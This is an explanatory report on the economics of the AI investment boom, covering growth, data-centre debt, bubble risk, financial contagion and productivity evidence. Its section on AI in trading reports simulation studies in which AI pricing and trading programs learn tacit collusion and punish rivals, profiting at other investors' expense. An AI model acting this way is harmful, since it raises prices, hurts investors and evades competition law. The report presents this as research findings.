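When a few companies account for a noticeable part of growth, their investment plans become a political concern. A government can't order Amazon to keep building, but it can make building cheaper and avoid decisions that might frighten investors. The incentive to do so is strongest before an election. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that the first estimate of third-quarter growth came out days before the midterms, and that President Trump told reporters on his way to a rally, "The country is doing unbelievably well".

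Tariffs are the clearest American example. In 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on most imports but exempted much of what data centres need. By the end of that year, the effective tariff was 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on other goods, according to calculations by Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, reported in Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). The lower rate saves the builder about $5 on the $70 of servers in the example above. The exemption is fairly easy to defend on economic grounds, because America makes few of these servers and a tariff would mostly raise the cost of the $30 of domestic work that depends on them.

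Congress has also failed to pass a bill that would have made building data centres more expensive. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have told state regulators to set standards so that data centres and other large users pay for the extra energy costs they cause. Two weeks later the bill won 57 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to proceed, according to a Taiwanese report by 吳 (2026), *AI軍備競賽推升美國經濟 高盛示警通膨恐推高0.5個百分點*.

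Critics of this protection first question how much it would benefit the economy. If most of the money goes to foreign suppliers, so does most of any subsidy for equipment. Furman's model also suggests that the economy could cope without the boom. If data centre spending returned to its old trend and the related rise in AI share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That slowdown would be noticeable but far from a recession. The loss of the share price gains accounts for about half of the effect, so protecting construction alone would leave much of the risk in place.

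The boom also takes resources from other industries. Furman points out that the economy was already near full employment with inflation above the central bank's target, so extra demand raises interest rates. Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Data centres are only one of several causes of high mortgage rates. But a government that supports data centres to raise growth may partly be moving electricians away from work on homes and factories. Carollo and colleagues add that demand for memory chips and other inputs has pushed up prices enough to raise overall inflation.

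Companies may also be building too much already. According to 吳's report, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by the world's central banks, estimates that AI investment may be 1.5 times the efficient level. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Slok, who credits AI with so much recent growth, also sees "zero financial payoff" outside the big technology companies. These views are compatible because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody makes a profit from it. If companies are overbuilding, public support makes the problem worse, and companies that expect to be rescued will take larger risks with borrowed money.

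Carpinelli and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that companies will build too little computing power. If demand for AI grows faster than they expect, a shortage would mean higher prices or worse service, and American developers could lose customers to Chinese ones. Nobody can forecast that demand reliably after Anthropic's sales grew roughly tenfold a year for two years. A government might therefore have good reasons to support data centres, such as keeping a lead over China in computing power, regardless of how much they add to GDP in a given quarter.

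## How AI could destabilise financial markets

Investors pay for data centres by buying shares in technology companies and, increasingly, by lending to those companies. If investors lose confidence in AI's future profits, the losses could spread far beyond the technology industry. The way banks and traders use AI could also destabilise markets, and so could an attack on a bank carried out with AI's help.

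### How much depends on AI shares

AI companies account for about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of some 500 large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of all listed shares in the world, so its AI companies account for about a quarter of the global total. These figures are somewhat high because the Bank's staff took their list of companies from the holdings of AI investment funds and counted each company's whole value, including businesses such as Alphabet's advertising.

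This concentration affects people who never chose to invest in AI. Someone who puts $100 of retirement savings into a fund that tracks the S&P 500 now has about $50 in AI companies.

The Bank judges whether shares are expensive by comparing them with government bonds. Suppose the companies in an index earned an average of $2.50 a year after inflation over the past decade for every $100 the index now costs. If government bonds pay 2% above inflation, shareholders get only half a percentage point extra for taking much more risk. By July this margin was approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000. Without the 30 main AI shares, it was still around its lowest since 2007, so AI is not the only reason for high prices.

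Shares look less expensive when compared with forecast earnings. According to a Chinese news report by 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, the Federal Reserve found in November that share prices had fallen relative to expected earnings over the past year because analysts had raised their forecasts. The ratio was still above its usual level. How expensive AI shares look therefore depends largely on whether the forecasts are right.

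### Is it a bubble?

A high price isn't necessarily a bubble. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, divide the price of an asset, P, into two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, what the asset's future payments are worth today after allowing for delay and risk. B is the bubble, the extra amount buyers pay only because they expect to sell for more later.

A bubble can survive among sensible investors, but only if it keeps growing. If they want an 8% return, a $50 bubble must be worth an average of $54 a year later. If it has a 10% chance of bursting and leaving nothing, it must reach $60 if it survives, because 90% of $60 is $54. The more likely a bubble is to burst, the faster it has to grow in the meantime.

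Statistical tests therefore look for prices that accelerate. One family, known as SADF and GSADF, fits a simple equation to many overlapping stretches of price data:

price now = a + ρ × previous price + random error

In a normal market ρ is close to 1, and a value clearly above 1 means explosive growth. SADF starts every stretch at the same date, while GSADF also varies the start, so it is better at finding several bubbles in one series. Another method, LPPL, looks for faster-than-exponential growth with increasingly frequent swings.

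None of these tests can distinguish a bubble from a run of good news, because prices also accelerate when investors gradually learn that AI will be hugely profitable. Wang and Chen therefore want to compare prices with estimates of F, but those estimates depend heavily on growth decades ahead, which nobody can forecast to within a percentage point. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, and its payments will then grow by 5% a year forever. An investor who wants a 9% return would value it at $1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $25. If the payments grow by 6% instead, the value rises by a third, to about $33.

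*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* sets out a plan for running these tests and bases its conclusion on evidence about revenue, spending and adoption. Wang and Chen think AI is a real technological revolution, with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They worry most about privately held model developers, speculative data centre projects and application companies with thin profits. Chipmakers have more solid support, since Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data centre products in one quarter. But those sales come from other companies' AI spending, so they would fall if that spending turned out to be a mistake.

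The best argument that AI is not in a bubble is that customers are paying for it. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, which few dot-com companies could have matched. The best argument that it is in a bubble is that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds, as many did on internet companies in 2000. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 paper by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not reliably lower the average return. A government therefore has good reason to prepare for a crash even though investors may have no reason to sell.

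### The debt behind the data centres

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly out of their profits. In 2025 their spending plans exceeded their cash, and they began to borrow heavily. The main borrowers are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five "hyperscalers" that own the largest data centres.

Estimates of the debt depend on what they include. The table combines figures from the two central banks, as reported by Dina (2026), *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 樊, 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together.

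| What it counts | Amount | Estimate by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds, all of 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England | Morningstar |
| AI debt issued in 2026, reported on 1 October | About $450 billion | Bank of England | Dina |
| AI computing debt issued in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | 樊 |
| Publicly traded AI computing debt outstanding | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve | 樊 |
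| Future leases and guarantees for data centres | About $3 trillion | Federal Reserve | 财联社 |
| Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Morningstar |

For comparison with the Federal Reserve's figure, new debt totalled $130 billion in all of 2023. AI computing now accounts for about 31% of new bonds from American non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023.

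Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that do not appear as debt in a company's accounts. For example, a hyperscaler promises to rent a data centre for 20 years from a separate company, which borrows $10 billion to build it. The loan is in the separate company's accounts, but the lender is relying on the hyperscaler's promise. The Federal Reserve thinks a downturn could cost technology companies far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

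Some of the lending has moved to private credit, loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the bond market. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that private credit's share of AI financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The Bank's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure spending will total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $800 billion of it from private credit. These loans are rarely traded, so there is no market price to show other lenders when one goes bad.

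The debt may also outlast what it paid for. Most of it runs for more than ten years and has financed buildings, which lose value if they can't power or cool the latest chips. The chips need replacing much sooner, although shortages have kept older ones in use. A company whose chips last five years and whose loan lasts 15 must pay to replace its chips twice before it has repaid the loan.

The hyperscalers can carry much more debt. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted an assessment that most technology firms owed little and had room to borrow. The hyperscalers owed just 3% of the outstanding dollar bonds of highly rated companies at the end of 2025, and most have credit ratings of AA− or better. Smaller data centre builders are less secure. Excluding refinancing, AI companies issued 41% of new American high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026. These bonds pay more interest because the borrower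 is more likely to default.

Some AI companies also fund their own customers. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a model developer that spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion of sales that it paid for itself. The deal may be sensible if the developer's customers later pay for the computing power, but until then outsiders can't tell how much of the demand is real. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers 14 such deals since 2023. Companies had provided about $300 billion in share purchases and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received money fails, its backers lose both their investment and the sales they expected from it.

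### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic shows how far promises can run ahead of income. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest flotation on record. The shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Within a week they fell below $83, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price. These swings suggest that investors have little idea what the company is worth.

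Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). At that quarter's rate, $68 billion a year, the commitments would take all of its revenue for about 13 years.

Growth could close the gap quickly. If revenue rose by 10% every quarter, the total would pass $895 billion in under five years. At 5% a quarter, it would take about six and a half. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, the total would pass $895 billion in two years, but Anthropic's annual revenue would by then be about $1.5 trillion, more than 4% of the size of today's American economy, so growth has to slow well before that.

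The commitments might support that growth, because Anthropic can't serve more customers without more computing power. They become dangerous if customers want less computing power than Anthropic has ordered or pay less for it. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned that cheaper rival models could disappoint investors, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The $895 billion would also be much easier to pay over ten years than over five.

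Anthropic's suppliers count on this money too. If a data centre owner has borrowed against a contract with Anthropic, a shortfall at Anthropic becomes a problem for the owner's lenders.

### How a fall would spread

The most direct effect of a crash is that shareholders feel poorer and spend less. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compared parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where they own few, and estimated that spending changes by about 3.2 cents a year for each dollar of stock wealth gained or lost.

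Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, calculated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash as large as the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion. If they cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $640 billion less a year. That is about 1.9% of the American economy, close to Gopinath's estimate of the damage to growth. Some of that money would have gone on imports, which reduces the effect on American output, but people who lost their jobs would also spend less, which increases it.

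The damage would be larger if investors had to sell. Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, makes this likely. For example, a fund with $100 of its investors' money that promises them twice the market's daily return holds $200 of shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving $80 of its investors' money and $180 of shares. To get back to twice its investors' money, or $160, it must sell $20 of shares when many others are selling too. Such funds hold only about $200 billion in the United States, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds of the same type. Hedge funds are a greater concern. The Bank of England reported in July that their borrowing from banks to buy shares had risen by around 40% in a year, to a record, and that their bets had become more concentrated in industries such as semiconductors.

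Pension funds would lose money on their shares, and many also hold assets that are hard to sell, such as private credit. A fund that suddenly has to pay cash on a losing contract would so have to sell what it can, usually government bonds and large companies' shares. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that pension funds and insurers increasingly use the same asset managers, so many might sell the same things at the same time.

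Lenders would then charge higher interest, including to companies with no connection to AI. Bank of England staff modelled a 45% fall in American shares over six quarters, together with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments. A business that borrowed at 6% would then pay 9.5%, if government rates stayed the same. In the model, British output fell by 2.2%. Higher borrowing costs caused about half of that fall, and lower share prices caused about 36%. Judging by this model, regulators have more reason to worry about the growth of AI debt than about high share prices alone.

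British banks had survived harsher scenarios in earlier stress tests. In the model, government bond markets kept working. But if hedge funds sold government bonds to cover their losses on shares, governments would find it harder to borrow just when they needed money to help the economy.

In November 2026, in the week that Anthropic floated, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value, some of which they soon regained. Hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but other markets were little affected, according to Morningstar. The financial system can therefore absorb a sharp, short fall in AI shares. The episode is much weaker evidence of how it would cope with a long slump in which AI companies could not repay their debts.

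### What the authorities warned in late 2026

The IMF, the ECB, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England issued warnings between October and late November 2026. They largely agree that banks are in good condition and that the danger comes from their links to hedge funds, private credit and other lenders outside the banking system.

The IMF's stress test, which modelled a general crisis rather than an AI crash, found that banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu say governments have less room to respond than in past crises because their debts are high.

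The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing hides the true demand for AI. Europe has few large AI companies, but European investors own shares in American technology companies and have been buying bonds that those companies issue in euros. The ECB described "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI firms, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

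The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for May had already called valuation pressures "elevated". In the survey for its November report, respondents mentioned AI more often than any other risk, citing share prices, complicated debts and AI-driven cyber attacks. Hedge fund leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) focused on contagion. As AI companies borrow in more markets, trouble in one market is more likely to spread to the others. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide.

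These warnings are not forecasts. A central bank has much more to lose by staying silent before a crash than by warning of one that never happens. The most useful part of the warnings is their data on debt, because private investors can't see most of these arrangements.

### AI in trading and banking

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of its uses were fully autonomous. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the regulators of major economies, named the main dangers of AI in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They include similar behaviour by many traders and dependence on a few suppliers.

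If many funds ask the same model what to do, they may all sell at once. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether language models herd, which means ignoring their own information and copying other traders. It repeated a classic experiment in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models herded less than people had, which suggests that AI advice could make some bubbles smaller. When told to maximise profit, however, the models herded in cases where herding was profitable.

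The experiment covers only one reason traders might sell together. Traders who ignore the crowd can still act alike if they use the same model and read the same news. Even without modern AI, several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days in August 2007, probably because one began to sell and pushed down the prices of shares the others also held. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and recover within about half an hour. These events show that similar or very fast programs can destabilise a market, but nobody has traced a comparable crash to language models.

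A subtler danger is that trading programs could learn to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and repeated those that had earned the most. They settled on prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. The threat of a price war kept the programs from undercutting each other. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

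*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that AI trading programs learned to collude in a simulated financial market. The programs had information about an asset's true value. Trading heavily on that information moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so the group earns more if every program holds back. In calm markets, the programs learned to punish any rival whose heavy trading moved the price. In noisy markets, they colluded by mistake, because a program that had bad luck with heavy trading stopped trying it, even though it would have been profitable on average. In both cases, prices revealed less of what the programs knew, and the programs profited at other investors' expense.

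Competition law would be hard to apply to this, because it mostly forbids agreements and these programs make none. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models also reach high prices, and that small changes in their instructions affect how high the prices go.

The best real-market evidence that pricing software can lead to collusion comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. Collusion is harder in financial markets, because they have many more traders and conditions change before a program can learn from many repetitions. Nobody has yet shown that AI traders collude in them.

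Banks' dependence on technology suppliers has already caused disruption, although not through AI models. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, including some at banks. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business interrupted services at several British banks. AI adds more shared suppliers. In the 2024 British survey, three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. If one of them withdrew a model or suffered an outage, many banks could lose the same function at once.

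### Attacks on banks and payment systems

The effects of a cyber attack can spread through the financial system because banks rely on each other's payments. Suppose Bank A expects $5 billion from Bank B in the morning and must pay Bank C the same amount by noon. If an attack shuts down Bank B's computers, Bank A must borrow the money or fail to pay. In November 2023, criminals disabled the American trading arm of ICBC, a large Chinese bank, and briefly left it owing $9 billion to an American bank that settled its trades.

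AI shortens the time banks have to protect themselves. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70% of known cases of exploitation in 2026, attackers used a flaw almost before the software's maker could patch it. That is over twice the share in 2021. Banks must therefore fix dangerous flaws within hours or days.

Hurried repairs are also a risk, because a faulty patch can stop a bank's payments just as an attack can. The Bank of England expects more frequent patching, and therefore more mistakes, even if defenders stay ahead of attackers. In its middle scenario, the big banks defend themselves well but a small supplier they share does not. In its worst scenario, known flaws pile up faster than anyone can fix them, and attackers hit several firms together. The PHP emergency in October resembled a mild version of the middle scenario. Banks in Japan went offline, although officials there knew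 of no successful attack.

Financial authorities responded within weeks of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British finance ministry issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They told boards to understand the threat well enough to oversee their firms' response, and firms to fix flaws faster, keep track of suppliers' software and prepare to recover from an attack. A joint group of banks and authorities met the same month and published guidance in June. The IMF also warned in May that AI-enabled attacks could threaten financial stability, and in June the FSB began consulting on how financial firms should adopt AI. The US Treasury's response includes a clearinghouse for software flaws.

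The British statement mostly restated existing duties, which makes sense because basic precautions stop many attacks, whether a person or an AI writes them. It gave little new help to smaller banks, which have fewer specialists and depend more on suppliers. The Bank is also considering stronger measures, such as asking important firms to show that they can rebuild their systems from scratch, or to have a stand-in service that keeps basic payments going. It wants to start using its powers over critical suppliers too, because a bank can't make a large software company work faster.

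In British tests, GPT-5.5 took just over 10 minutes to solve a difficult exercise that would take an expert about 12 hours. But nobody was defending the practice networks in these tests, and banks are among the best-defended targets. The evidence so far is a stronger reason to spend heavily on recovery and shared suppliers than to believe that AI can already bring down a major bank.

### Too large to fail?

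A company is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government would feel forced to rescue it. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to check whether the company can repay.

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $100 for a year and has a 20% chance of failing and repaying nothing. Lenders who want $105 back on average must demand about $131, because 80% of $131 is $105. If the government guarantees the loan, they will accept $105. The developer saves $26 if it succeeds, or $21 on average. Taxpayers have a 20% chance of paying $105, so they also lose $21 on average. The guarantee is a gift from taxpayers to the developer, even though taxpayers usually pay nothing. An unspoken promise has the same effect if lenders believe it.

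The argument over government support for AI companies became public in November 2025, when OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and had annual revenue of around $20 billion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the chips. After an outcry, she said the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other developers would take a failed company's place.

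That month, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked White House officials to promise in writing not to bail out OpenAI or its competitors, according to Quartz. She accused companies of a familiar plan to "make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout". She has since pressed for the Treasury and commerce secretaries to answer questions in the Senate. Warren also fears that if the government owned shares in an AI developer, it would have a reason to rescue the company and to regulate its safety less strictly.

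Sacks's argument is strong as far as the product is concerned. If a developer failed, a court could sell its models and data centres, and most customers could move to a rival. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, which was inconvenient but not disastrous. A bank is harder to close than an AI developer because its depositors can all demand their money on the same day.

The argument is weaker for the debts. Another developer could serve Anthropic's customers without taking on its $895 billion of commitments, so suppliers that had built data centres for Anthropic would still lose the income. If several developers failed together because demand for AI was lower than expected, there might be no healthy rival willing to pay enough for the equipment to repay the lenders. Governments might then rescue the lenders rather than the developers. They might also save a developer for military reasons,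 even if its failure posed no threat to the financial system.

After the 2008 crisis, regulators made large banks hold more capital and plan for their own orderly closure. No such rules cover AI developers. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend restricting lenders instead, by making banks hold more capital against loans to AI companies and private credit funds and capping how much they lend to any group of these borrowers. That would make AI investment somewhat more expensive now, but a later government could let a developer fail without also having to rescue the banks.

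## Measured effects on productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it can rise just because workers get more machines. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used. A productivity gain can last for decades, unlike the boost to growth from building data centres. In experiments, AI often helps people do particular tasks faster. But most firms have noticed no effect on their own productivity, and nobody knows how much of the recent rise in American productivity comes from AI.

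### Experiments on workers

Customer support is one of the easiest jobs to study, because a company can count the problems each person resolves. In an early study that *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises, AI raised support agents' productivity by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff with an AI assistant worked faster and got higher ratings from customers, but customers came back for more help about as often as before. Looking only at speed and ratings would therefore have overstated the benefit. The experiment also can't show whether Alibaba saved money, which depends on what the assistant costs and what staff do with the time they save.

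Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's results, and less-educated people gained most. When the participants later worked without AI, education still made a difference, so the assistant had not taught the less-educated group everything it had helped them do. The participants worked alone, with no colleagues, customers or company records, so the result can't show how much of a normal job would benefit.

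Some people gain nothing from using AI. In Anand and Idan's *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model helped on average, but people who were bad at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Participants' grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would benefit. A firm's gain may therefore depend on how well it trains its staff to use AI, but the experiment measured learning, so it can't show how much AI would raise an experienced employee's output.

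The results for programmers conflict. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that an AI coding assistant raised output by 26% on average in a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Counts of finished work can also be misleading, because developers may split the same job into more pieces.

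METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to *AI coding tools and productivity*. Yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

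METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, newer models and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some of the tasks best suited to AI to avoid doing them without it, and other developers refused to take part.

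This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 20 of the 100 hours, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero. Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers often do something else while an agent works.

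*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled experiments on programming. In laboratories, AI improved the average result by 0.73 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical programmer above about three-quarters of those working without it. The estimate was 0.19 for companies and close to zero for open-source projects, and neither was statistically significant. The company estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain, but it is far enough below the laboratory estimate that laboratory results are a poor guide to the effect on a whole firm.

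Even a reliable result for one task is a poor guide to a firm's productivity. Suppose a software company spends 100 hours adding a feature to its product, 30 of them writing code and 70 deciding what to build, checking the code and getting approval. If AI halves the coding time, the feature takes 85 hours, and the same staff can build about 18% more features. Even if coding took no time, they could build only 43% more. The gain shrinks if AI-written code takes longer to check.

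Most of the programming results come from experiments with models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so the results probably understate how much AI helps programmers now.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the survey. Firms adopted AI slightly faster than they had expected. In surveys up to early May, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

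The Bureau has changed its question twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. In October 2026 an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms saying yes was 24.6% just before that change and 24.2% just after, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

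Large firms are more likely to use AI. Across six surveys ending in early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter employed 32% of workers.

Other sources give much higher figures because they ask different people or define use differently. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two of them. The payments company Ramp counts businesses in its own data that paid for an AI product. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's data are not a national sample. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people about their organisations, and more than a third of its respondents work for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm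 Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, publishes the closest European equivalent to the Census survey. It found that about 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). An October 2026 survey for the European Commission found a higher figure, but it included software that helps managers schedule or assess staff, which doesn't always use AI. Most users in that survey described their use as limited and experimental (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions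 falters*, 2026).

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| Ramp | US businesses in its data that paid for AI | September 2026 | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
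| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI | 2025 | 20% |
| European Commission | Smaller and mid-sized EU firms that use AI or software to manage staff | October 2026 | 42% |

Europe may not be far behind the United States. The rate for American firms with 10 to 49 employees was 22% to 24% in October 2026, when the Eurostat figure was a year old. But the two surveys ask different questions, so a gap of a few percentage points would mean little.

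### Whether firms have noticed a difference

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had affected their staffing, 95.7% reported no effect, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Many of those firms did not use AI, so the figure is weaker evidence of AI's effect on those that did.

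Only 21% of EU firms that use generative AI already see benefits from it, according to Euronews' *IA générative* (2026). Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026) reports that many firms expect lower costs rather than higher sales. Lower costs would mean higher productivity if firms produced the same amount with fewer workers or less equipment.

These answers are less surprising given how little time many people spend using AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If an employee uses AI for 1.5 hours a week to do work that would once have taken two, they save half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. A manager would struggle to notice that, since sales and staffing often change by far more. The surveys are therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms, but weak evidence against small ones.

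Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, looked for productivity gains using statistics instead of asking managers. She found that labour productivity was higher where more European firms had adopted AI, especially for recognising images and automating processes. Her method controls for lasting differences between the groups she compared, but it can't rule out that firms doing well for other reasons had more money to spend on AI. The study comes from Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce that wants governments to support adoption.

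The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, a little under half a percentage point a year. They also expect it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. The same productivity gain across the whole economy would be valuable but far from transformative.

### From saved time to a national forecast

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known attempt to turn task savings into a forecast for the American economy. His basic equation was:

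rise in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Each task counts towards the share in proportion to its economic value. Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the value of work. He assumed that it would be cheap enough to use for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of the total. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour made up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on all costs was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

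The gain Acemoglu estimated would be worth about $235 billion a year to an economy the size of America's today. American spending on data centres and related equipment is now more than three times that. Some data centres serve foreign customers and not all the equipment is for AI, so the comparison can't show whether the spending makes sense. But if Acemoglu was right, investors should expect a disappointing return.

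He thought even 0.7% might be too high, because the early experiments covered fairly easy tasks. But his inputs predate almost everything AI agents can do. The table shows how larger inputs change the estimate.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
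| 38% | 14.4% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

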